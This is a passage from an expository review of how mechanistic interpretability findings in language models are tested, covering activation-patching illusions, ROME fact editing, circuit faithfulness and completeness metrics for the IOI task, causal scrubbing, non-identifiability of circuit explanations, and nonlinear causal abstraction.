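The second number is now 1, which never happens in normal use, so the output changes. Patching only the first number gives (1,0), which doesn't affect the output. Patching only the second replaces 0 with 0. Patching along the diagonal changes the output because it turns a difference between the inputs in the first number into a change in the second. To the researcher, the diagonal looks like a direction that tracks the input and controls the output.

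Makelov and colleagues call the first number's direction "causally disconnected" and the second's "dormant", and they found a similar combination in GPT-2 small. On the IOI task, the S-Inhibition Heads mainly signal whether to avoid the first or the second name in the sentence, so patching in this signal from a sentence with the names in the opposite order should make the model answer "John". The researchers looked for the signal with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction to have the desired effect when patched. They applied DAS to the ninth layer's MLP, which Wang and colleagues had not found to contribute significantly, and to the residual stream just after that layer.

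| What they patched | Effect in the MLP | Effect in the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of the direction that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the unread part | 0% | 13.9% |

In the MLP, patching everything slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching one direction removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared without the unread part, which cannot influence the output by itself. The residual stream gave similar results in the first three rows, as one would expect if the model really uses the direction. (There, "read" means read by the Name Mover Heads when they decide where to attend, so other heads can still respond to the remainder.)

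Large parts of an MLP's activation space have no effect on its output. In GPT-2 small, a matrix turns each MLP's 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, which leaves at least 2,304 dimensions with no effect. Makelov and colleagues could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. Since this works with random weights, the effect of a trained direction is poor evidence that the MLP has learned to carry the signal.

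### The reply, and what survives on each side

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as an ordinary feature of how networks represent things. Activations vary with the input in many directions, and there is no reason to expect later layers to use all of them. A direction that the network uses can therefore also have a part that later layers don't use.

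Wu and colleagues use a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper to illustrate a problem with that paper's test. For an input $x$, the network has three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The third number carries the input, and patching it from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. When Wu and colleagues kept only the part of its direction that affects the output, the result was 1.8, so the test seems to reject a good direction.

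This calculation uses the remaining part at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line that this part spans, which means rescaling it to length 1, here $(0,2,1)/\sqrt{5}$. The change in output is then

$$\left(\frac{(4,0,4)\cdot(0,2,1)}{\sqrt{5}}\right)\left(\frac{(0,2,1)\cdot(0,2,1)}{\sqrt{5}}\right) = \frac{4}{\sqrt{5}}\cdot\sqrt{5} = 4$$

and the output is 5, as it should be. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but it removes it. This doesn't rescue the toy network as an example, however. Its output reads only one direction, so the misleading direction also becomes $(0,2,1)/\sqrt{5}$ after the same treatment and passes as well. The test cannot separate good directions from bad ones in this network, and Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction there artificial.

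Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, although the model gets over 90% of these sentences right, and they would have treated this as a failure to find anything. They also point out that the normalised effect can exaggerate how much the model's behaviour changed. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the effect is about 50%, but the model behaves almost exactly as before. In the IOI result, though, the patch did shift the model's confidence, even if it rarely changed the answer. "Mary" typically starts out more than 30 times as probable as "John" and ends up about 6.5 times as probable.

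Makelov and colleagues also reported that such directions can change which city the model gives for a landmark. Wu and colleagues object that Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. A direction trained this way may simply produce the donor's answer. This criticism doesn't apply to the IOI experiment, which tested the direction on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

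The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Wu and colleagues' own search gave an interchange accuracy of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, and they too concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues are still right that changing the output by patching a direction doesn't show that the network normally uses it. Wu and colleagues are also right that an unread part alone doesn't discredit a direction, and that a direction that rarely changes an answer is a weak finding to begin with. Before trusting a direction, researchers should patch the whole component, remove the unread part and test on examples not used in training. If the direction has a large effect but the whole component has none, the effect probably depends on a pathway that the patch created.

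### Editing a fact in a layer that may not store it

In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a variant of activation patching called causal tracing to look for facts inside language models. They disrupted the model's recall with noise and looked for the activations that restored the answer, which pointed to particular MLP layers. They then used an editing method called ROME to change the weights of such a layer so that the model would, for example, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* reports a success rate above 90% on the queries tested. Both results seem to show that those layers store the facts.

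In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that where causal tracing locates a fact does not predict where editing works best. This refutes the claim that tracing shows researchers which layer to edit. According to Makelov and colleagues, the editing method ROME can work even on weights that supposedly don't encode the fact. So a successful edit is no evidence that the edited layer stored the fact, although it may have. Neither result refutes the claim that the traced layers matter for recall, since that claim rests on the tracing experiment itself.

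Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. ROME adds a simple correction to the matrix that produces an MLP's output, which has nearly the same effect as intervening along one direction of the MLP's activations. They calculated such directions for edits to GPT-2 XL and measured success on a scale where 1 means the model gives the new answer a probability of 1. When they removed the unread part of each direction, every score fell below 0.001. So the edits, like the misleading patches, may create a pathway in any MLP layer between the parts that handle the fact, even if that layer has nothing to do with the fact. Wu and colleagues' objection to training on single pairs applies to the patching experiments, so it doesn't weaken this result.

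Mechanistic Validity describes another reading of the tracing experiment, in which the layers process the subject of the sentence but do not store facts about it. Disrupting the layers would damage recall under either reading. Edits often disturb related knowledge, which fits this second reading better but isn't conclusive. One could test this by editing the Eiffel Tower's location and measuring how much the model's answers about its height and builder change. If the layer stored separate facts, a precise edit should not change those answers.

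### Does the component carry what its label says?

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined attention heads that pass several of the usual tests. The study used three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen, Llama and Mistral versions) and prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. Each head could provide four kinds of evidence:

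- Necessity: ablating the head damages one kind of prompt more than the others.
- Decodability: a probe can read information about the task from its activation.
- Reversal: putting the original activation back repairs the damage.
- Transfer: moving the activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt makes the model add.

The clock-time prompts in Qwen gave promising results on the first three. Zeroing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which divides its probability by about 6.5. It lowered the log-probability by at most 0.486 on the other kinds of prompt. Restoring the leading head's activations on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Probes identified the kind of prompt from Qwen's selected heads with 77% to 91% accuracy.

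Moving this head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. A control donor prompt, which asked for the same computation as the target, raised it by 1.338. Without that control, the first result would have looked like a successful transfer of addition. The head was passing on something about the prompt in general, and other candidate answers rose too. Quirke's main table lists eight heads or groups of heads that repaired at least 70% of the damage when restored on the prompt. None of them passed the transfer test with its controls. Some did almost nothing, some moved the answer the wrong way, and the controls matched the effects of the rest.

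A method that can't detect transfer would produce the same failures, so Quirke tried the approach on cases where it should work. Adding a direction known to represent a task raised Qwen's success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open, but never worked when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. In a small network trained on addition and subtraction, an edit raised the rate of switching from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the best random control. However, only one of three training runs had developed a state that the method could be tested on. The main experiment moved the output of an attention head in a large model against the prompt's instructions, and neither check tested that.

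The failures therefore don't establish that these models lack a portable representation of addition. The full set of controls also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. But the failures do show that the first three kinds of evidence don't imply the fourth. This matters more for a claim like "this head makes the model add", which requires the head's activation to work in another prompt, than for "this head helps with clock times", which doesn't.

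### Checking that an effect is specific

*When Circuits Are Too Broad*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes "mechanistic unit tests" for interventions that change the target behaviour but may be changing much else. There are four checks, which could look like this for head 9.9:

| Check | Example | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance rewrites | "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a drink to" | The head's effect disappears, although the task is the same |
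| Matched negatives | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave Mary a", where the next word is not a name | The intervention has as much effect as before |
| Off-target damage | Ordinary text that doesn't involve choosing between names | Predictions get worse there too |
| Cheap baselines | The same intervention on a randomly chosen head | The baseline does equally well |

The matched negative would have helped test the rival claim about clauses. If the head marks the ends of clauses, its effect shouldn't depend on whether a name comes next, because both versions of the sentence contain the same clause.

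The paper also recommends testing interventions at several strengths and plotting the effect on the target task against the damage to other tasks. Suppose a strong intervention on a proposed circuit lowers accuracy on the target task by 60 points and on other tasks by 20, while a weaker intervention on random heads lowers them by 30 and 10. Both interventions do one point of damage elsewhere for every three on the target, even though the circuit looks twice as effective. The comparison is fair only at strengths where both interventions have the same effect on the target.

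A controlled case study and a small pilot on the language model distilgpt2 support the proposal. Interventions in these studies failed on negated sentences or responded to particular words, which was not apparent from the target behaviour alone. The studies show that such failures occur, but not how common they are in published work.

Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion I3 — Specificity* adds a check for directions. If a direction represents the subject's grammatical number (singular or plural), patching it should change how the model treats the subject's number but not the object's. Quirke's control with the same computation similarly varies something other than what the label names.

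Whether an ablation's effect can be specific to a task also depends on the size of the parts ablated. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of whole components with circuits made of single neurons across tasks. The component circuits varied little between examples of the same task, but unrelated tasks also shared most of their components, because the circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. The neuron circuits differed between tasks, but also between examples of the same task. Damage from ablating a whole MLP block is therefore weak evidence about any particular task, and a set of neurons that explains the model's behavior on one example may not explain it on another.

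## Testing a whole circuit

A circuit that explains a behaviour should still produce it when the rest of the network is switched off. It should also include every part the network uses for the task and no others. Wang and colleagues formalised these requirements as faithfulness, completeness and minimality, and applied them to their circuit for the indirect object identification (IOI) task.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

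To run a circuit $C$ on its own, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average over sentences containing three unrelated names. They wrote $F(C)$ for the average logit difference that the circuit still produces between "Mary" and "John", and $F(M)$ for that of the full model. The circuit is faithful if the gap between them is small:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

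The full model's logit difference is 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, or 13%, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

Faithfulness can't reveal a missing duplicate. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits side by side, and either one is enough to do the task. One of them alone is perfectly faithful but explains only half of what the model does. The completeness standard therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when a researcher removes the same set of parts $K$ from both. For every $K$ inside the circuit, this number should be small:

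$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

In the example, removing the known circuit from both the proposed circuit and the model leaves nothing in the first and a working duplicate in the second. Similarly, knocking out all three Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference by only 5%, because the Backup Name Mover Heads take over. A circuit without the backups would therefore no longer match the model after this knockout.

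The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets that a greedy search built step by step to maximize the mismatch. The random subsets and the classes produced only small mismatches. The greedy search found mismatches of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). The circuit therefore met the completeness standard least well. The subsets responsible mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what they had in common.

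A circuit can also be too large. Minimality requires every part $v$ to make a difference after the removal of at least one set $K$ of other parts:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

The definition includes $K$ because a head with a backup would look useless if a researcher removed it alone. Every head in the circuit changed the result by at least 1% of the model's logit difference. This test is easy to pass, since the researchers could choose, for each head, the $K$ that made its contribution visible.

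A simpler circuit without the Negative and Backup Name Mover Heads was about as faithful as the full one. Removing random subsets of heads or whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but the greedy search found similarly large mismatches with the model for both circuits.

### Causal scrubbing

None of these standards tests what the parts compute. If Wang and colleagues had given every head the wrong label, the three scores would not have changed. In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced a test that does depend on the labels.

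The researcher first writes the hypothesis as a graph. Each node is a quantity that some part of the network supposedly represents, and the arrows show which quantities are used to compute others. If a quantity has the same value on two inputs, the hypothesis implies that the corresponding activations are interchangeable. The algorithm then makes as many of these swaps as it can in a single run.

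Take a network that reads three numbers and has parts A, B and C, which all feed into D. The hypothesis is that A represents whether the first number is above 3, B whether the second is, and D whether at least one of them is. C and the third number are supposed to be irrelevant. A test on the input (5, 6, 7) could go as follows:

1. D should be "yes" here, so choose another input on which it should also be "yes", such as (8, 0, 4).
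2. On that input, A should be "yes" and B should be "no". Choose a new input for A whose first number is above 3, such as (9, 1, 2), and one for B whose second number isn't, such as (2, 3, 8). Take C's activation from any input at all.
3. Compute A with 9 as the first number, but take the other two numbers from a random input. Compute B in the same way, keeping only the second number, 3.
4. Compute D from these versions of A, B and C, and score the network's answer against the right answer for (5, 6, 7).
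5. Repeat this for many inputs and random choices, and compare the average score with that of the intact network.

The network is now working from fragments of several inputs, but it should perform as well as before if the hypothesis is right. Redwood Research ran this test on a small transformer that classifies sequences of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. On their scale, 100% is the intact network's performance and 0% is its performance when scored against shuffled answers. The network scored 88% under a hypothesis that described what three attention heads check and where two of them get their information. It scored 84% when the hypothesis instead included details about the third head, and 72% when the two hypotheses were combined.

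The method also exposed a gap in a well-known account of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token after it will come next. In a two-layer model, the simple version of this account recovered only 35% of performance. The researchers then revised the hypothesis to let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and to include several other routes for information, which raised the figure to 86%. Because they made these changes knowing the score, 86% is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it would have been on a first attempt.

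A fall in performance refutes the claim that the exchanged activations are interchangeable for this behaviour on this data. It doesn't show which part of the hypothesis is wrong, because all the exchanges are made at once. Testing looser versions of the hypothesis, as Redwood Research did with the brackets, helps to locate the error.

Performance can also stay high when the hypothesis is false. If two properties, such as honesty and formality, always go together in the dataset, a hypothesis about one permits the same exchanges as a hypothesis about the other. A vague hypothesis permits few exchanges, and a hypothesis that every detail of the input matters to every part permits none, so it always scores 100%.

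Errors can also cancel out. The Negative Name Mover Heads make the model less likely to output the correct name, so testing a hypothesis that omits them scrambles their output and improves performance, which can hide a loss elsewhere. Exchanging two correlated activations independently can also remove harmful noise. Redwood Research suggested letting an opponent add detail to a hypothesis wherever this would change the score most, so that authors could not benefit from leaving things out.

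### Statistical tests of six circuits

An 87% score is hard to judge without knowing what other circuits would score. In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned standards much like those of Wang and colleagues into statistical tests. They treated a circuit as a set of edges, the connections between components, and set three strict requirements:

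- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the full model as the other way round (within 10 percentage points of 50%).
- **Independence:** after removal of the circuit, how well the rest of the network does on an input should be unrelated to how well the full model does on it.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should have a larger effect than removing an edge from an irrelevant path. The researchers estimated the second effect by adding random paths to the circuit.

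The tests covered six circuits. Two came from Tracr models, which are small transformers compiled from a written program, so their true mechanism is known.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr: proportion of "x" tokens so far | pass | pass | pass |
| Tracr: reversing a sequence | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction, in a small transformer | fail | pass | pass |
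| IOI, in GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than, in GPT-2 small (ending a war that began in 1673 in a later year) | fail | fail | fail |
| Docstring, in a small transformer (naming the next argument in a Python function's documentation) | fail | fail | pass |

A circuit passes one of these tests when the data show no violation, so a test with too little data would pass almost any circuit. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real violation. The failures are more informative than the passes, and they show that none of the four circuits found in trained networks is an exact and self-contained account of its task.

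The same four circuits are still far from arbitrary. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the network. This still held for every circuit except docstring when the random circuits could include edges from the published one.

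Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges, and about 20% of the IOI circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. The IOI result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that every head in that circuit matters. Wang and colleagues tested whole heads and, for each one, looked for a setting in which it had an effect. A head can matter in such a setting even if several of its connections do nothing.

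The tests themselves may have a problem, because removing the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when the researchers used activations from altered sentences as replacements. This did not happen when they replaced activations with zeros (zero ablation).

### How the score depends on the method

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the IOI circuit fixed and changed only how they measured its faithfulness.

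| Change in method | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate the edges outside the circuit instead of the heads | much higher |
| Use activations from single sentences instead of averages | lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | lower |
| Use more sentences to compute the averages | higher |
| Test only sentences in which "John" comes before "Mary" | higher than with the names the other way round |
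| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | much higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and token positions, so the version of the test that ablates edges and distinguishes positions fits their hypothesis best. The median score on that version was well over 100%. The circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full model did, so something outside the circuit normally reduces the difference.

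Averaging before dividing gives a different result from averaging after, because the model's logit difference is very small on some sentences. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing sentence by sentence gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Miller and colleagues found a few sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but overshoots or undershoots it on many individual sentences.

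Some of these choices change the question that the experiment answers. In the Tracr model that computes the proportion of "x" tokens, one edge carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing the edge's activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the edge seems to be outside the circuit, but zero ablation destroys the positions and makes it seem to be inside. In an earlier comparison, the true circuit included this edge, but the search for the circuit used replacements from other inputs, so three automated discovery methods appeared to have partly failed. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the true circuit and to search for it, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

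One recommendation for the IOI task is to use zero ablation if the circuit is meant to explain why the model outputs a name at all, and mean ablation if it only has to explain which name the model chooses. Two papers that use different ablations for this reason can both be right, because they test different hypotheses. Differences in sample size or in the order of averaging are harder to justify this way, because they don't reflect different hypotheses about the circuit.

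### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Faithfulness scores are also used in automated searches, where a program proposes many circuits and the researcher keeps the one with the best score. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the score is a good basis for this choice. They ran four discovery methods up to 30 times each on four tasks in pretrained language models, including IOI, and compared pairs of circuits of the same size found by the same method. The faithfulness score measured how close a circuit's output probabilities were to the model's. The researchers then measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model (or, for greater-than, a valid year) on new prompts.

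The circuit with the worse answers got the better faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the discovery method. Geng and colleagues call this misranking. They found similar rates with two other scores, one based on logit differences and the other on probability differences.

In the misranked pairs, the preferred circuit did worse by an average of only 0.9 to 2 percentage points, depending on the method. Each task had 100 test prompts, which the researchers ran three times with different replacement activations, so for a task with one answer per prompt, one point is three runs out of 300. Chance probably explains some of the misrankings. The measure of behaviour isn't independent of the problem either, because the researchers had to replace the rest of the network to get any answers from a circuit.

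Zero ablation did much worse. It misranked 38% to 44% of the same pairs, and for one discovery method the average loss was nearly 12 points. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made their own variants of the published greater-than circuit. Scores based on zero ablation ranked pairs of these variants no better than chance, misranking 53% of them with an average loss of about 26 points.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replaced activations. The circuit's parts still compute, but they receive unusual inputs from the rest of the network, and a circuit can score well by handling those inputs well. To test this, they took 100 misrankings that had persisted on new prompts and restored some of the intact model's signals. In 96 cases, at least one selection of signals corrected the ranking on both the original and the new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring roughly 5% of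 the possible groups of signals was enough. Because the team chose the cases and tried up to 50 selections on each, the experiment shows that replaced activations can cause misranking, but not how often they do.

### Does the circuit make the same mistakes?

GPT-2 small assigns a higher probability to the wrong name than to the right one in fewer than 1% of IOI sentences. A one-line program that always outputs the right name would therefore match the model on more than 99% of sentences, although it shares none of the model's mechanism. The program would never match the model on the sentences the model gets wrong.

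Reproducing the model's errors is a severe test, meaning one that a false account would probably fail. Many mechanisms lead to the right answer, because that is what the task rewards, but far fewer lead to the same wrong answer on the same sentence.

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) applied the test to published circuits and circuits found by automated methods. The table gives their results with mean ablation. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit's average performance equals the model's.

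| Circuit | Faithfulness | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, published (26 heads) | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| IOI, from ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| IOI, from Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| IOI, from EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Docstring, published (8 heads) | 1.017 | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Docstring, from EAP-IG | 0.651 | 65.6% | 69.4% |

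The docstring circuit with the lowest faithfulness reproduced the largest share of the model's errors. All three automated methods were designed to match the model's full output probabilities, including on sentences it gets wrong, so the result can't be explained by a search that targeted only correct answers.

Agreement on errors and agreement on right answers both matter. The IOI task has only two candidate names, so a circuit that guessed at random would reproduce half of the model's errors. The published circuit reproduces only 15.2% because it is better at the task than the model it is supposed to explain. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the activations outside the circuit with ones from single sentences, error agreement rose to 40.6%, but agreement on right answers fell to 91.2%. Part of the apparent improvement in error agreement may be noise.

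Circuits may agree with the model less often on its errors because models tend to make errors when they are nearly undecided, so a tiny discrepancy in the circuit can flip the answer. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with right answers that the model was equally unsure about. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, this removed the gap for one circuit in a Llama model. Its agreement on right answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7%, below its 54.9% on errors. A gap remained for every IOI circuit in the table.

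Much of what the published IOI circuit lacks is in the model's other attention heads. Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to restore at particular positions in the sentence, and added 63 head-position pairs to the circuit. On 26,000 new sentences, of which the model got 225 wrong, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. The larger circuit reproduced 137 more errors but lost about 106 right answers, so its average agreement with the model over all sentences hardly shows the improvement.

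The additions did better than random additions of the same kind, and better than shifting the output towards the subject's name. The second comparison matters because such a shift can reproduce many errors without explaining any. Zhang and colleagues therefore regard error reproduction as a necessary but not sufficient test.

Wang and colleagues had tried something related in 2022, when they used the circuit to predict where the model would fail. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the part that introduces both names and the part in which John gives something away. The model preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead. This supports the claim that the model relies on repetition. But the algorithm as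 stated would discard both names and have nothing left to output. The model still preferred "Mary" in over three quarters of cases, so it must be using something that the algorithm leaves out.

### Reading "the circuit recovers 90% of performance"

A percentage like the IOI circuit's 87% usually compares two averages. The circuit's average logit difference was 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full model. A difference of 3.10 makes "Mary" about 22 times as probable as "John", while 3.56 makes it about 35 times as probable. The 87% doesn't measure how many answers the circuit gets right or how much of the mechanism it contains.

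The meaning of 0% also varies. Wang and colleagues set it at the point where the two names are equally likely, Zhang and colleagues at the performance of an empty circuit, and Redwood Research at performance on shuffled answers. The same 26 heads score 87% in one paper and 95.6% in another, so percentages from different papers aren't comparable unless the methods match. Scores also depend on what the researchers left running outside the circuit. The IOI circuit scored 87% with every MLP in the model intact.

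A circuit that scores 90% may be missing parts that account for more than 10% of the performance. For example, it would score 90% if it omitted one part that contributes 30% and another that normally subtracts 20%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports large imbalances of this kind. One circuit in Pythia-70m had a faithfulness of 3.48, where 1 is a perfect match, while two in a Gemma model had 0.07 and 0.23. Adding more features moved the scores toward 1 slowly, and sometimes moved them away from it. A score near 1 is more convincing if it stays there as the circuit grows and holds for most individual inputs.

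A 90% score alone supports the claim that these parts are enough to produce most of the average effect on these inputs, when everything else is replaced in this way. If random circuits of the same size don't score much lower, the choice of parts explains little. Claims about what the parts compute require causal scrubbing or experiments on the intermediate steps, and claims that nothing is missing require a search for counterexamples, such as the greedy search.

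A few months after causal scrubbing was published, one of its authors wrote in a comment that they had been wrong to think they knew what its percentage scores meant. They would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored 95%, but at 20% or 50% they could not tell whether it was basically wrong or mostly right with minor factors missing. They proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as finding inputs that make the model fail.

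## Testing against rival explanations

A circuit can be faithful, complete and minimal but still be the wrong explanation, because another circuit or algorithm might pass the same tests. Researchers call it non-identifiability when several incompatible explanations fit the available evidence equally well.

Nobody can list every rival explanation of a large model, but researchers can do so for a network with a handful of neurons, and they have found a great many.

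### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network in their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each. An explanation had to include the neurons that matter and the logical operation each one performs.

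To search for circuits, they first ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. For each of these, they listed every way of reading its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

They then searched in the other direction, starting from two logical formulas for XOR. For each formula, they looked for neurons that behave like its intermediate values when an experimenter swaps activations between inputs. They found 159 placements of these values in neurons that passed every swap, including some for each formula.

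As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the formula search. No network had only one circuit explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations. Preferring the sparsest circuit did not narrow them to one. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

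Méloux and colleagues conclude that an explanation can meet the field's usual criteria perfectly without being the only one that does. They accept that this may not hold for large language models, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

Some of these rivals are more alike than you would expect from the totals. For one circuit in a similar network, the paper's appendix lists 24 readings. Twelve label a certain first-layer neuron "not both inputs are 1", and the other twelve label it "neither input is 1". The neuron's activation is highest when neither input is 1, lower when one is, and lowest when both are, so the label depends on where the researcher draws the line between "on" and "off". A description with three levels would replace both labels.

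Other readings differ only in situations that never arise. In some, a second-layer neuron detects whether at least one of two first-layer neurons is on, and in others it copies the first of the two. These readings make different predictions only when the first neuron is off, which means both inputs are 1, and the second is on, which means neither input is 1. No input can cause this. An experimenter could force the neurons into that state, but would learn little about how the network normally works. The total therefore overstates the number of substantially different mechanisms, though the standard tests still can't distinguish between the readings.

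### Causal abstraction, and how much the mapping can do

The formula search is an example of causal abstraction. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm and a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. If changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding activations in the network, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network. The usual score is interchange accuracy, which here is the share of activation swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

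Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method behind the disputed patching directions, searches for such mappings automatically. The search normally covers only linear mappings, which rotate the activation space and assign some of the new coordinates to each variable, although the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear ones.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without it, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched to any network that solves the task. The proof covers swaps between activations that inputs can produce, and makes five assumptions:

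- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- In every layer, some set of activations would produce any given output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If a layer's activations determine the input, a sufficiently complicated mapping can recover the input and run the algorithm itself. It can then return activations that make the network output the algorithm's answer, so the network contributes very little.

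Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are realistic. They show that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second if rounding is ignored. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every output in practice.

The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists but not that training will find it. In the experiments, training often did find one. Sutter and colleagues used the IOI task and tried to match Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters to an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second. The two smallest models never learn the task, but flexible mappings could still align the algorithm with them. The match was perfect on randomly initialised models of every size. These models don't satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem also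 occurs in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

Restricting the mapping to linear functions makes it possible for a match to fail. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but a flexible mapping scored almost perfectly throughout training. The linear mapping's score roughly followed the model's performance. A good linear score is therefore evidence about the model, although linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so the mapping itself may account for part of the score.

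Allowing only linear mappings can lead a researcher to reject a correct algorithm, because a linear mapping will miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that there was no known example of a causal variable stored this way in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such representations. Linear mappings are therefore a reasonable default for language models, but examples may be missing partly because researchers have mostly looked with linear tools.

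Testing on unfamiliar content is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with others, its accuracy was low. The mapping had learned something specific to the names it was trained on, so the earlier perfect score was no evidence of a general mechanism. A paper that reports a match should state what kind of mapping it allowed, how well the same kind of mapping does on a copy of the network with random weights, and whether the match holds for new content.

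### Two algorithms for adding on a clock

Modular addition works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered small networks that add modulo 113 and found an algorithm based on rotation. Later that year, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues called it the Clock algorithm and described a second one, the Pizza algorithm, in networks of similar design.

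Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. With $p$ numbers and a whole-number frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$. The Clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two points to obtain the angle $w(a+b)$, using identities such as

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

It then gives each possible answer $c$ a logit proportional to

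$$\text{Clock:}\quad \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

which is largest when $c$ is the right answer.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. Their midpoint is

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

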